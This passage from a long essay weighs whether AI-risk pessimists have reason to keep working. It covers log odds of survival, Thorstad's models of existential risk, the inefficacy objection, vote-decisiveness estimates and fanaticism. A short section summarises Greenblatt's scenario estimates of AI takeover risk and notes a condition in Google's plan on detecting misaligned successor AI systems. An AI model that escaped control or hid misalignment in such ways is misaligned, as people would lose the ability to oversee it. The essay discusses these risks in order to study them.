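| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% | 0.1 |

Yudkowsky had already used this curve in a 2017 dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. An investor worries about a company that builds trading drones for poor countries and whose head shows no interest in security. She hopes that good advice could raise the chance of a secure product from 0 to 10 percent. A security expert answers that hard work multiplies the odds instead of adding percentage points. Advice might make success five times as likely and still only move the odds from 1,000,000 to 1 against to 200,000 to 1 against. If the chance were already 15 percent, the expert would think it sensible to look for improvements. The same fivefold increase in the odds would then raise the chance to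 about 47 percent.

Adding one bit to a very small chance raises it only slightly, as a matter of arithmetic. The claim that a given amount of work adds about the same number of bits whatever the starting odds is empirical and could be false. It is plausible if humanity survives when the quality of its preparations, plus some luck, exceeds a threshold. When the preparations fall far short, only extraordinary luck could make up the difference, and slightly better preparations hardly help.

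But the chance may also be low because people have done little work so far. In Cotton-Barratt's model of unknown difficulty, each doubling of effort adds about the same number of percentage points to the chance of success, whether that chance starts at 5 percent or 50. A pessimist who thinks alignment is like that has no reason to expect less from the next doubling just because the odds are poor. She needs to know why her estimate is low before she can tell what more work would achieve.

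### Whether a bit has any value

An objection to Yudkowsky's proposal is that people care whether humanity survives, and log odds matter only because of that. Gaining one bit of log odds adds 167 times as much probability of survival when starting from 50 percent as when starting from 0.1 percent, so it would be a serious mistake to value the two gains equally.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* defends Yudkowsky's proposal to change the goal from survival to raising the log odds of survival, as a remedy for a psychological problem. People who see no decent chance of reaching a goal often do nothing, when they should do whatever gives them the best chance. They could try to change their psychology, but that is hard. They could persuade themselves that success is likely, but a false belief tends to spread errors to other beliefs. The piece concedes that a new goal may also change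 people's choices, but holds that a false belief would distort them more.

Often the new goal makes no difference to her choice. Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so the option that gives humanity the best overall chance also gives it the highest log odds. But averaging bits can lead her to choose the worse option. Suppose the chance of survival is 1 percent, and a cautious project would certainly raise it to 2 percent. A bold project has one chance in ten of raising it to 30 percent, but otherwise lowers it to 0.1 percent. The bold project is better because it gives an overall chance of 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 3.09 percent, yet on average it loses about 2.5 bits, while the cautious one gains about one. She should therefore work out the overall chance first and then convert it to bits. Yudkowsky expects most desperate schemes to do harm, and his post warns against justifying them with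 convenient false assumptions. That is a reason to lower the estimates for a bold project, but not to average bits.

Bits are also misleading when someone weighs survival against other things. The woman in the earlier example valued survival at 100 units and would lose 0.5 by making an effort. For her, one bit is worth 8.2 units if the chance of survival starts at 10 percent, but only 0.1 if it starts at 0.1 percent, which is less than she would lose by making the effort. Her answer might be different if she counted everyone else. With about 8 billion people alive, a tenth of a percentage point is equivalent to about 8 million lives, though one person's share of such a gain would usually be far smaller.

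The log scale is still useful for measuring progress. Ten bits would take a 0.1 percent chance to 50.6 percent. The first adds 0.1 percentage points and the last adds 16.7, but if ten groups contributed one bit each, it would be arbitrary to give the most credit to whichever came last. On the log scale, they contributed equally. But if a pessimist's 0.1 percent already allows for what the other nine groups will probably do, this is no reason for her to value her own bit more highly. Yudkowsky accepted that enough bits would mean survival, but he expected only a handful of projects to supply any.

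Evidence also adds up on this scale. If she observes something twice as likely in a world where humanity survives as in one where it doesn't, her estimate should rise by one bit. The scale helps her notice the difference between one chance in a thousand and one in a million, both of which are easy to round to zero.

### Working hardest where the curve is steep

If effort adds bits at a steady rate, it raises the chance of survival most when that chance is near 50 percent. The slope of the probability curve is 0.25 at 50 percent and 0.0099 at 1 percent, about 25 times lower. Yudkowsky gave this as a reason for working less hard than he used to. He had worked hardest when survival looked about 50 percent likely, and had knowingly burned himself out to some degree, which he did not regret. By 2022 he thought the chance was far lower, so he was taking some time partly off and trying a little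 less hard.

The low slope supports easing off only if a person has something better to do with the effort. She could save her strength for a later year when it will count for more, but not if she expects the odds to worsen steadily until the end. In that case, the argument for easing off depends on the value of rest, family or other work. Yudkowsky seems to have had this in mind, since he wrote that he could be kinder to himself if the world was ending anyway.

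The flat stretch may also apply to only one project. In the 2017 dialogue, the expert recommends giving up on what nobody can save, but she also suggests the investor could support a different drone company with a competent leader. Someone at the bottom of the curve for one approach to alignment might be much higher on the curve for another approach, or for work on coordination.

Ruby Bloom's *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) applies the same idea to a whole life. Bloom thinks people should work more and play less in the middle of what Bloom calls the "S-curve of hope", where there is a clear and specific hope, and should sacrifice less of the present at the bottom. Bloom credits Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, with describing this as a trade between one's selves in different worlds. The self in a world where effort matters more works harder, and in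 exchange the self in a bleaker world gets more time for hobbies.

The trade between these selves is a policy that one person adopts before she knows which world she is in. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that humanity's chance of survival will turn out to be 50 percent or 1 percent. She could plan to work 50 hours a week in both cases, or 60 hours in the hopeful case and 40 in the bleak one. Her expected working time is the same under both plans. If an hour does 25 times as much good in the hopeful case, the uneven plan achieves about 18 percent more, since (60 × 25 + 40) ÷ (50 × 25 + 50) ≈ 1.18. That assumes the sixtieth hour is as productive as the fortieth, which is doubtful, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

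The policy also requires her to recognise which world she is in. If she can't, she has to work the same hours in both, and most of the good she can expect to do will come from the hopeful case. She may also be biased, because she is tired and concluding that the situation is bleak would let her rest. Bloom observes that depression makes predictions gloomier and that certain doom can be easier to bear than uncertainty. Both would push people towards thinking they are on the flat part of the curve when they are not.

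Bloom puts humanity's chance of survival at perhaps 3 or 5 percent and keeps working to be ready to use any unexpected luck.

### When survival depends on two problems

Suppose that alignment has a 20 percent chance of success, global coordination has a 10 percent chance, and the two are independent. If survival requires both, its chance is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent. If either is enough, humanity dies out only if both fail, so the chance of survival is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 percent.

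| Improvement | Survival if it requires both | Survival if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 28% |
| Alignment rises from 20% to 25% | 2.5% (gain of 0.5 points) | 32.5% (gain of 4.5 points) |
| Coordination rises from 10% to 15% | 3% (gain of 1 point) | 32% (gain of 4 points) |
| Both rise | 3.75% (gain of 1.75 points) | 36.25% (gain of 8.25 points) |

If survival requires both alignment and coordination, progress on alignment helps only in the 10 percent of cases where coordination also succeeds. If either is enough, it helps in the 90 percent of cases where coordination fails, so the five points on alignment are worth nine times as much.

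The choice between the two problems also changes. When survival requires solving both, it is better to improve the weaker one, as long as a percentage point is equally hard to gain on each. When solving either is enough, it is slightly better to improve the stronger one. The bottom row shows that improvements reinforce each other in the first column of results, where 1.75 is more than 0.5 + 1, and partly duplicate each other in the second, where 8.25 is less than 4.5 + 4. A person who thinks survival requires both should be glad that others are working on the problem she has not chosen, because their success makes her work more valuable.

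Plans that need many things to go right are weaker than they look. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's safety plan of April 2025 to work. If the conditions were independent and each were 80 percent likely, all eight would hold only about 17 percent of the time. A condition is much more likely to hold if it can be met in several ways. For example, one of Google's would hold if developers can either align the AI system they use to build its successors or easily spot when it is misaligned.

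For this reason, *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends looking for the path to survival with the fewest conditions. It favours the work of Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who compared four possible futures and judged "Off Switch and Halt" the best strategy. Governments would build the means to stop dangerous AI development and then use them. But a plan with few conditions can still have poor odds. A plan with one condition that is 5 percent likely is worse than Google's plan would be with eight conditions that are each 80 percent likely.

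In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then consider the different ways in which something could save it. This method is a good test of extreme pessimism. If there were four independent ways to survive, each with a 20 percent chance, humanity would have a 59 percent chance of surviving. To put the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent, a pessimist would have to give each of the four only about a 2.6 percent chance.

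She could fairly reply that alignment and coordination are not independent, since fierce competition between companies might ruin both. In the example with two problems, suppose coordination succeeds only in worlds where alignment succeeds too. The chance of survival then falls from 28 to 20 percent if either is enough, but rises from 2 to 10 percent if survival requires both. A common cause of failure weakens the case for having several alternatives, but it also makes meeting a long list of requirements more likely than multiplying their separate probabilities would suggest.

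### When coordination buys time

Coordination is neither useless without alignment nor a full substitute for it. An agreement to slow down would give researchers more time, and they might then succeed or fail. With c for the chance of coordination:

Chance of survival = c × (chance of alignment with extra time) + (1 − c) × (chance of alignment without it)

The two simple cases are the extremes of this formula. If alignment is impossible without extra time, survival requires both a halt and alignment. If a halt would save humanity even without alignment, the chance in the first bracket is 1 and either one is enough.

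Suppose alignment has a 20 percent chance of being solved at the present pace and a 50 percent chance if a slowdown gives researchers extra time. In the earlier example of unknown difficulty, where each doubling of total research added about 10 points, that increase would take three doublings. If the chance of coordinating a slowdown is 10 percent, humanity's chance is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 23 percent. Raising the chance of coordination to 15 percent adds 1.5 points, because a slowdown improves the chance of alignment by 30 points and is now 5 points more likely.

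Raising the chance of alignment at the present pace from 20 to 25 percent adds 4.5 points to the chance of survival. If the research would help only after a long slowdown, the same five-point increase would add only 0.5 points. A researcher who thinks a slowdown unlikely therefore has a strong reason to work on methods that hurried developers could use. Someone who can influence governments might still do more good through coordination, if she could raise the chance of coordination by 20 points as easily as others could raise the chance of alignment by 5.

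Greenblatt (2025) makes a more detailed comparison of this kind in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. He ranks five scenarios by how much institutions are willing to do, and estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent in Plan A, rising to 75 percent in Plan E. In Plan D, a small team inside an AI company works on safety with limited computing power. Plan E has almost no dedicated effort, and the priority is to create political will. He concludes that most effort should go into improving outcomes in Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. The figures are one person's judgement, but the large gap between them implies that the willingness to use safety methods could matter as much as the methods themselves.

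An agreement can also make things worse. If careful companies keep to it and a careless one secretly breaks it, alignment may be less likely to succeed with the agreement than without it. The difference between the two chances in the formula is then negative, so making such an agreement more likely would lower the chance of survival.

### Surviving into another dangerous century

All these calculations treat survival as worth a fixed amount. But humanity could survive AI and die of something else a century later, which would make surviving AI worth less. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that, for this reason, believing existential risk is very high usually undermines the belief that reducing it has astronomical value, which rests on how many people could live in the future.

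His simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord, has three assumptions. Each century that humanity survives has the same value v, each brings the same risk r of extinction, and nothing has any value after extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 percent it is worth 999.

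Now suppose people remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later risks as they are. The risk falls from r to (1 − f) × r, so the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it brings the value of this century plus the value of the future after it, which together come to v + v × (1 − r) ÷ r = v ÷ r. The gain is therefore:

(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20 percent, halving it saves humanity in 10 percent of cases, for a future worth five centuries. If the risk is 2 percent, halving it saves humanity in 1 percent of cases, for a future worth fifty centuries. Both are worth half a century, and removing this century's risk entirely would be worth only one century.

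Pessimism weakens the case for effort further if effort removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk. Removing one point is worth 0.01 × v ÷ r, which is ten times as much at a 2 percent risk as at 20 percent. Better later centuries don't strengthen the pessimist's case for effort much. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 50v when the risk is 0.2 percent but 0.5v when it is 20 percent. If every century has the same value, even removing a tenth of the risk in all of them at once is worth only five ninths of a century at a 20 percent risk.

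Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, reach a related conclusion in economics. Having children can partly make up for parents' own mortality, but not for human extinction. The risk of extinction therefore makes people more impatient, and the greater the threat, the less incentive they have to invest in avoiding it. They offer this as an explanation of why humanity spends so little on preventing catastrophes.

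Thorstad claims that reducing risk is worth more if the world is in fact safer. These results don't mean that believing in a lower risk makes the world safer, though the title of a Vanderbilt University press release, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), could give that impression.

Under his model, the advice to work hardest in the middle of the curve also no longer holds. If effort adds log odds at a steady rate, each unit raises the chance of surviving the century by r × (1 − r). Multiplying this by v ÷ r gives a value of (1 − r) × v. This value keeps rising as the world gets safer, instead of peaking at 50 percent, because each rescue saves a longer future.

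### The time of perils

Many pessimists would reject the assumption that the risk is constant. They think humanity is passing through a "time of perils", an idea Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. New technologies have given humanity the power to destroy itself, but if it learns to manage them, the risk will fall to a low level and stay there. Surviving the dangerous period would then secure a very long future.

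Thorstad agrees that this could restore the astronomical value, but only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the risk is 20 percent per century during the perils and 0.1 percent afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries if the perils last two centuries, 2.8 if they last ten and 0.1 if they last fifty. He compares someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person should spend a lot on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

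For someone who expects almost all the danger to come from AI and within this century, pessimism has the opposite effect from the one in Thorstad's simple model. The table assumes one dangerous century followed by a risk of 0.1 percent per century, so surviving the dangerous century is worth 1,000 centuries.

| Risk this century | Value of removing a tenth of it, if the risk stays the same for ever | Value if the risk then falls to 0.1% |
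|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 centuries | 20 centuries |
| 50% | 0.1 centuries | 50 centuries |
| 90% | 0.1 centuries | 90 centuries |

Cutting a 90 percent risk by a tenth means removing nine percentage points, which may be much harder than removing two points from a 20 percent risk. If a given effort instead adds a fixed amount to the log odds of survival, it raises the chance of survival most when the risk is 50 percent. Its value again peaks there, because surviving this century is worth the same at every level of present risk.

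Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Pessimists attribute the risk to powerful technology, and future technology will be more powerful. *High risk, low reward* examines three reasons for expecting safety anyway. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how this would happen or how much it would help. Thorstad argues that even a world government would not be enough. It would have only twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5 percent of the world's population, and about six times as many as India or China, but the risk has to fall by a much larger factor.

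Leopold Aschenbrenner, who modelled the economics of existential risk, argues that richer societies will spend more on safety because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments but points out that consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety research can also create dangers. For example, technology for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could deflect one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which pessimists deny.

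Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the existential risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. A few colonists on Mars would be very unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

None of these answers addresses the reason most relevant to the pessimist here, which is that AI itself could end the time of perils. A superintelligence that reliably did what people intended might help them manage every later danger. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a note, and *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) explicitly considers only arguments that do not appeal to AI. This is a large omission, but to rely on it the pessimist has to believe that an aligned superintelligence would enormously reduce other risks and keep them low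 for thousands of years, and that nobody would use it to create new ones.

The argument is also weaker if she expects humanity to survive because of a ban. A ban with a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year would last a century on average, and the danger would return when it ended. The ban could still lead to lasting safety if people used the time to solve alignment.

Even a small chance that the perils will end can make reducing this century's risk much more valuable. Suppose she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the risk will fall from 20 percent this century to 0.1 percent in each later one, and a nine in ten chance that it will stay at 20 percent. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 20 centuries in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Its expected value is therefore 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 2.1 centuries, over twenty times what it would be if the risk were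 certain to stay constant. Uncertainty about the level of constant risk has a similar effect. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, notes that economists' estimates of the annual risk differ by a factor of ten or more. If risks of 10 percent and 1 percent per century are equally likely, surviving this century is worth (10 + 100) ÷ 2 = 55 centuries, while a risk halfway between them would make it worth only 18.

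A participant in an online debate, *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, raised the harder objection that preventing extinction this year might only postpone it to the next. He knew of no model that showed how reducing the near-term risk raises the chance of lasting safety. This link is easier to imagine for AI than for most dangers, since solving alignment would remove a cause of the risk. But delaying a dangerous system by a year without making progress in the meantime would achieve little beyond the delay.

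Thorstad's argument matters most to people who want to reduce existential risk for the sake of the far future. He accepts that some ways of reducing it may be worth paying for because they benefit people alive today. Someone who wants her children to grow old has the same reason to prevent a catastrophe in 2035 whether humanity would otherwise last another two centuries or another million years.

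## Whether one person can make a difference

A parent who wants to prevent a catastrophe in 2035 may doubt that anything she does could affect it. She can't settle this from her P(doom), which measures how likely the catastrophe is, not how much she could change that likelihood.

The probability of a disaster is a separate question from whether one person can reduce it, as an example from online debates about AI safety shows. In it, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads if you hand over your wallet, and he points out that hell is 50 percent likely. He is right about the odds, but that gives you no reason to pay, because he almost certainly can't affect the coin. Someone who argues that work on AI risk must be worthwhile because P(doom) is high is reasoning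 like the stranger, since she also needs to show that the work would lower P(doom).

### The inefficacy objection

An act makes a difference if the outcome, or its probability, would have been different without it. According to the inefficacy objection, ordinary contributions to large problems fail this test. Millions of people cause climate change by driving and flying, but the harm seems to be the same whether or not one of them drives today. The political philosopher Catriona McKinnon has examined this thought as a source of despair. A researcher could say the same of her work on alignment, and an engineer of his work on a dangerous system. This is troubling, as Fanciullo explains in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, because if no single act makes a difference, its effects seem to give nobody a reason to avoid it, and people who act on their reasons will together bring about the bad outcome.

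A contribution that probably makes no difference might still make a very large one. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) argues this with the example of a butcher who orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on his orders. But a customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing him to order 25 more. On average, buying one chicken therefore adds one chicken to his orders.

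Kagan then corrects this picture. Suppose 67 people buy a chicken that day. The fiftieth purchase prompts the second crate, but the fiftieth customer makes no difference, because the next customer would have prompted it without her. A purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. Similarly, the scientist who solves alignment could make no difference if a rival would have solved it a month later, still in time.

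Some contributions look too small to have any chance of mattering. In another of Kagan's examples, a torture machine has a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. One switch adds so little current that the victim apparently can't feel it, but all thousand together cause agony. Kagan argues that at least one switch must make a difference to the pain. With no switches on, the victim says he is not in pain. If each setting felt exactly like the one before, he would have to give the same answer with all thousand on, but at that setting he says he is in pain. His answer must therefore change somewhere, even if only from a confident no to a hesitant one, and at that point a single switch makes a difference to what he feels.

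Philosophers still dispute whether a series of small changes in something as vague as pain must include one that makes a difference. Survival is a simpler case. If 50,000 years of research would save humanity and 10,000 would not, then with everything else held fixed, one more year must change the outcome at some point in between.

### When a system absorbs small changes

Even if such a threshold exists, one person may have no realistic chance of triggering it. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, describes Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000. By Kagan's reasoning, each buyer should expect to cause about one extra T-shirt to be printed. That would require a 1 in 5,000 chance that exactly 18,001 people buy one this month.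 After years of sales below 16,000, the chance is much lower, and a buyer who knows this should expect to cause essentially no extra T-shirts.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains are full of such buffers. Shops throw away some meat anyway, and ranchers base their herd sizes mostly on their land, budget and the price of feed. The buffers can be small, as long as people can rely on them. Kagan's calculation is correct for a customer who knows nothing about where the threshold lies, but people often know a good deal about it.

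His opponents can reply that buffers also respond to demand. If Richard's sales fell for several years, he would presumably print fewer T-shirts, so a purchase could have an effect through the size of his reserve. And if a buffer is too big for all the likely buyers together to make a difference, a campaign to buy T-shirts would be pointless for the group too, so what one person has reason to do would not conflict with what everyone has reason to do.

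Whether a pessimist can make a difference depends a lot on the kind of system she hopes to influence. Suppose a government ignores any petition with fewer than a million signatures, and the campaign against superintelligence reliably collects about 50,000. One more signature then achieves almost nothing, at least through the petition itself. In alignment research, by contrast, nobody has years of data showing where the threshold is.

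### What one vote is worth

A week before the 2008 American presidential election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin used forecasts for each state to estimate the chance that a single vote would decide it (*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, 2009). Because Americans choose a president state by state, the researchers multiplied the probability that a voter's state would be necessary for victory by the probability that the vote there would be tied in that case. The chance was 1 in 60 million on average, and about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado.

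Odds like these give a selfish voter no reason to vote. But suppose one candidate had been worth just 10 dollars more than the other to each of about 300 million Americans. The average vote, with a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, would then have had an expected value to the country of 300 million × 10 ÷ 60 million = 50 dollars. As the population grows, a vote is less likely to decide the election, but more people benefit if it does.

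Other models give chances as low as 10⁻⁹⁰, which no number of beneficiaries could make up for. For example, if a million other people vote, and each independently has exactly a 51 percent chance of choosing the favourite, the chance that they tie is about 10⁻⁹⁰. But nobody knows the 51 percent that precisely. If the voter knows only that the favourite's share will fall between 46 and 56 percent, and considers every total in that range equally likely, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 100,000, because one of about 100,000 possible totals is a tie.

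Toby Ord has found a minimum that requires much less information, which Andrew Gelman discusses on his blog in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024). It assumes that the probabilities of the possible totals rise to a single peak and then fall. With n voters, the underdog wins in about n ÷ 2 of the possible totals. Since the peak is on the favourite's side, a tie is at least as likely as any one of these totals, and so at least as likely as their average:

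Chance of a tie ≥ 2 × (chance that the underdog wins) ÷ n

If the underdog has a 10 percent chance of winning an election with a million voters, one vote has at least a 1 in 5 million chance of deciding it. This minimum doesn't help when the underdog has almost no chance. In California, for example, Gelman expects 15 to 20 million people to vote in a presidential election, but puts the chance of a tie at far less than 1 in 20 million. One of his readers objected that the chance is zero if someone has already rigged the count.

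### What one researcher is worth

The pessimist can make a similar calculation about research, with much worse data. In the earlier example of unknown difficulty, alignment takes between 10,000 and 10 million researcher-years, and the first 10,000 have not solved it. The chance that one more researcher-year solves it is ln(10,001 ÷ 10,000) ÷ ln 1,000, or about 1 in 69,000.

This would be her chance of making a difference only if nobody else did any more work. Suppose that, whatever she does, others will add 10,000 researcher-years before superintelligence arrives, bringing the total to 20,000. If the solution takes 15,000, they will find it without her. Like Kagan's customer, she makes a difference only if the total falls just short without her year, which means that the solution takes more than 20,000 researcher-years but no more than 20,001. The chance of that is 1 in 138,000. The table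 shows how her chance changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance that one person's extra year makes the difference |
|---|---|
| Nobody else does any more work | 1 in 69,000 |
| Others add 10,000 researcher-years | 1 in 138,000 |
| The same, with a 20% chance that no solution exists | 1 in 173,000 |
| The same as the second row, but the solution could take up to 10 billion researcher-years | 1 in 276,000 |
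| The same as the second row, but she takes a post from someone 90% as productive, who then leaves the field | 1 in 1.4 million |
| AI agents bring the total to 1 million researcher-years | 1 in 6.9 million |

The shape of the range matters less here than what other people and machines will do. In the second row, 10,000 researcher-years add ten percentage points to the chance of success, an average of 1 in 100,000 each. Because the model assumes that nobody knows where the threshold is, this average is a fair guide to what one year adds, as Kagan would expect. Someone who knew that a company would ignore any solution that delayed its next product would be in the same position as Richard's customer.

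Whether someone else would have done the work also depends on which is scarcer, posts or good applicants. If every post has many good applicants, the person hired adds only the difference between her work and what the next candidate would have done. But if that candidate finds other work on alignment, the field still gains almost a full researcher. Cheap AI agents reduce the value of an ordinary year's work, but they could also multiply what one person gets done. Someone whose direction adds a hundred researcher-years of useful agent work would be back to a 1 in 69,000 chance.

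A few people have far better odds. Suppose the nine members of a company's board vote on whether to halt a dangerous project, and a halt would raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point. If each of the other eight is equally likely to vote either way, they split four to four 27 percent of the time, so the ninth member's vote has about a 1 in 370 chance of saving humanity. If each of the others is 90 percent likely to vote against a halt, that chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. Someone outside the company might have a 1 percent chance of persuading an adviser who in turn has a 10 percent chance of changing one member's vote. If the other eight members are again equally likely to vote either way, the outsider has about a 1 in 370,000 chance of saving humanity.

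Tiny probabilities are hard to tell apart intuitively. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* records Gelman's objection to treating them all as practically zero, because chances of one in a million and one in a billion lead to very different decisions when a lot is at stake. With 8 billion lives at stake, the first is equivalent to 8,000 lives and the second to 8. A chance of 1 in 138,000 is equivalent to about 58,000 lives. That chance falls to 1 in 690 million, or about 12 lives, if AI agents do most of the work, she replaces someone nearly as good, and companies have only a one in ten chance of using the solution. All these figures depend on an invented range of difficulty and leave out the chance that her work does harm.

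### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

In 2007 Yudkowsky named cases like the one with the stranger and the coin "Pascal's mugging", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to live as a believer. A mugger who knows that his victim chooses by expected value can get her money without a weapon. However little she believes him, he can promise a reward large enough to make paying look worthwhile.

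Critics sometimes describe work on AI risk in these terms. The comparison is unfair for most of the figures above. The chance of dying on the road in Sweden in a given year is around 1 in 50,000, and Swedes still consider it reasonable to wear a seat belt. The criticism is more serious when the argument relies on the far future. Suppose a very speculative scheme has a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of securing 10³⁰ future lives. Its expected value is 10¹² lives, which is far more than 58,000, so the researcher should apparently abandon alignment and work on the scheme. The same is true if the chance is only 1 in 10²⁵, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish these two probabilities.

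Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for preferring a gamble with an arbitrarily small chance of success to a certain good whenever the prize is big enough. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. In a simplified version of one of his arguments, someone starts with the certainty of saving one life. A 99 percent chance of saving a thousand seems better, and a 98 percent chance of saving a million seems better still. Each further step cuts the probability by 1 percent of its current value and multiplies the number of lives by a thousand. After about 2,750 steps, the chance of success is one in a trillion. If each gamble is better than the one before, and if "better than" carries over from step to step, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain.

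To avoid this conclusion, she has to name a step at which a thousand times as many lives fail to make up for a very slight loss of probability, or deny that "better than" is transitive. She could also say that value has an upper limit, since the later steps involve more lives than the universe could hold. But near that limit, saving many more people would add almost no value. The main problem with Wilkinson's own position is that whoever makes the most extravagant promise can dictate how she lives. A person who accepts every such gamble will almost certainly spend her life making sacrifices and never see a result.

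In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton proposes that instead of always maximising expected value, people treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Each person sets their own threshold, and Monton puts his at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, which was roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk such men ignored.

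With any limit, the answer depends on how a person divides up her options. Suppose a researcher's year of work has a 1 in 138,000 chance of making the difference. By Buffon's standard, she should ignore that chance, but not the chance of about 1 in 6,900 that twenty such years would have. If she decides year by year, she will therefore never start a career that she would have chosen as a whole. And if 10,000 people each ignore the value of one year's work, together they give up ten percentage points. The same problem arises with how outcomes are divided. Every possible order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability far below Monton's limit, so anyone who treated each order as impossible would conclude that the cards could not end up in any order. To avoid this, a person has to group the orders first, and Monton's rule doesn't specify how.

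Monton's limit would rule out the mugger and the speculative scheme, but it is low enough to allow the research, since even one second of her work has about a 1 in 900 billion chance of making the difference. She therefore doesn't need to resolve the dispute about fanaticism if she cares mainly about people alive now and has some ordinary way to help. She would still have to decide how much of her own life to give up for other people, and she can't work that out from an estimate of lives saved.

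### Helping without making a difference

Someone might distrust all these calculations and still feel that she should do her part. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, offers a way to make sense of this. She rejects the assumption, shared by the inefficacy objection and Kagan's reply, that an act can help to bring something about only if it can make a difference to it. Her example is a voter who hopes Clinton will beat Trump and thinks her ballot makes some small progress towards that result, without imagining that it will decide the election.

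Nefsky's main example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water, and ten thousand men in a desert are suffering from thirst. People can pour their water into a cart, and it will be divided equally among the men. One pint gives each man about one extra drop, which he can't feel. *The problem of collective impact* (Asker 2023) sets out Nefsky's view that pouring in a pint can still help if the men's relief might fail to come partly because too few people contribute, and might come partly because enough do. By contrast, people who scoop water out of a sinking ship don't help if pumps that cannot fail are about to start anyway.

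A pessimist who isn't a fatalist can meet both conditions. Humanity might die out partly because too few people worked on alignment, and it might survive partly because enough did. But meeting the conditions doesn't establish how strong her reason to help is. They hold equally for an hour's work and for a career, and for odds of 1 in 69,000 and 1 in 690 million. Asker argues that Nefsky's account fails the standards Nefsky applies to others, including that the reason must be strong enough to outweigh a minor inconvenience. To choose between two ways of helping, the pessimist would still need a rough idea of what each is likely to achieve.

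Nefsky's view of obligation is more useful for planning a life. She argues that people should refrain from driving and flying enough of the time, but not on every occasion, so one afternoon's drive doesn't show whether someone has met the obligation. If the same view applied to AI, the pessimist would have to contribute substantially over the years but could take a weekend off without failing.

### Fair shares, membership and integrity

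Other reasons for contributing, such as fairness, don't depend on whether the contribution helps. If people share a duty to prevent a catastrophe, it is unfair to leave the work to others and enjoy the benefit. This gives each person a reason to do their fair share, though it is hard to say how much that is when most people do nothing.

Trying to do a fair share can also lead someone to choose the wrong task. Kagan mentions a case from Parfit in which five people save 25 lives, though four would have been enough. If each takes credit for a fifth of the result, each has saved five lives. The fifth person then seems justified in staying, even though she could leave and save someone else who will otherwise die. A pessimist who joins a well-staffed project just to do her share may be making the same mistake.

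Belonging to a group that succeeds together may matter in itself. On Christopher Kutz's account, a person who intentionally does her part in a joint project can later say, with the others, "we did it". Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, doubts that this can justify an otherwise useless contribution. If pouring in a pint of water doesn't help, it is unclear why it should count as doing one's part. And if showing solidarity is enough, a person could do so by holding up a banner and keep her water.

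She uses an example to test a related view, that simply adding to the total makes someone a participant. Two starving hikers need food from a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. One passer-by has five dollars, another has ten and a third has only a quarter. The first two can buy three bars by pooling their money, and adding the quarter wouldn't buy any more. On this view, adding it would still make the third person a participant, but that person hardly seems morally required to do so. Being a participant can make helping more meaningful, but it can't replace the possibility that the contribution helps.

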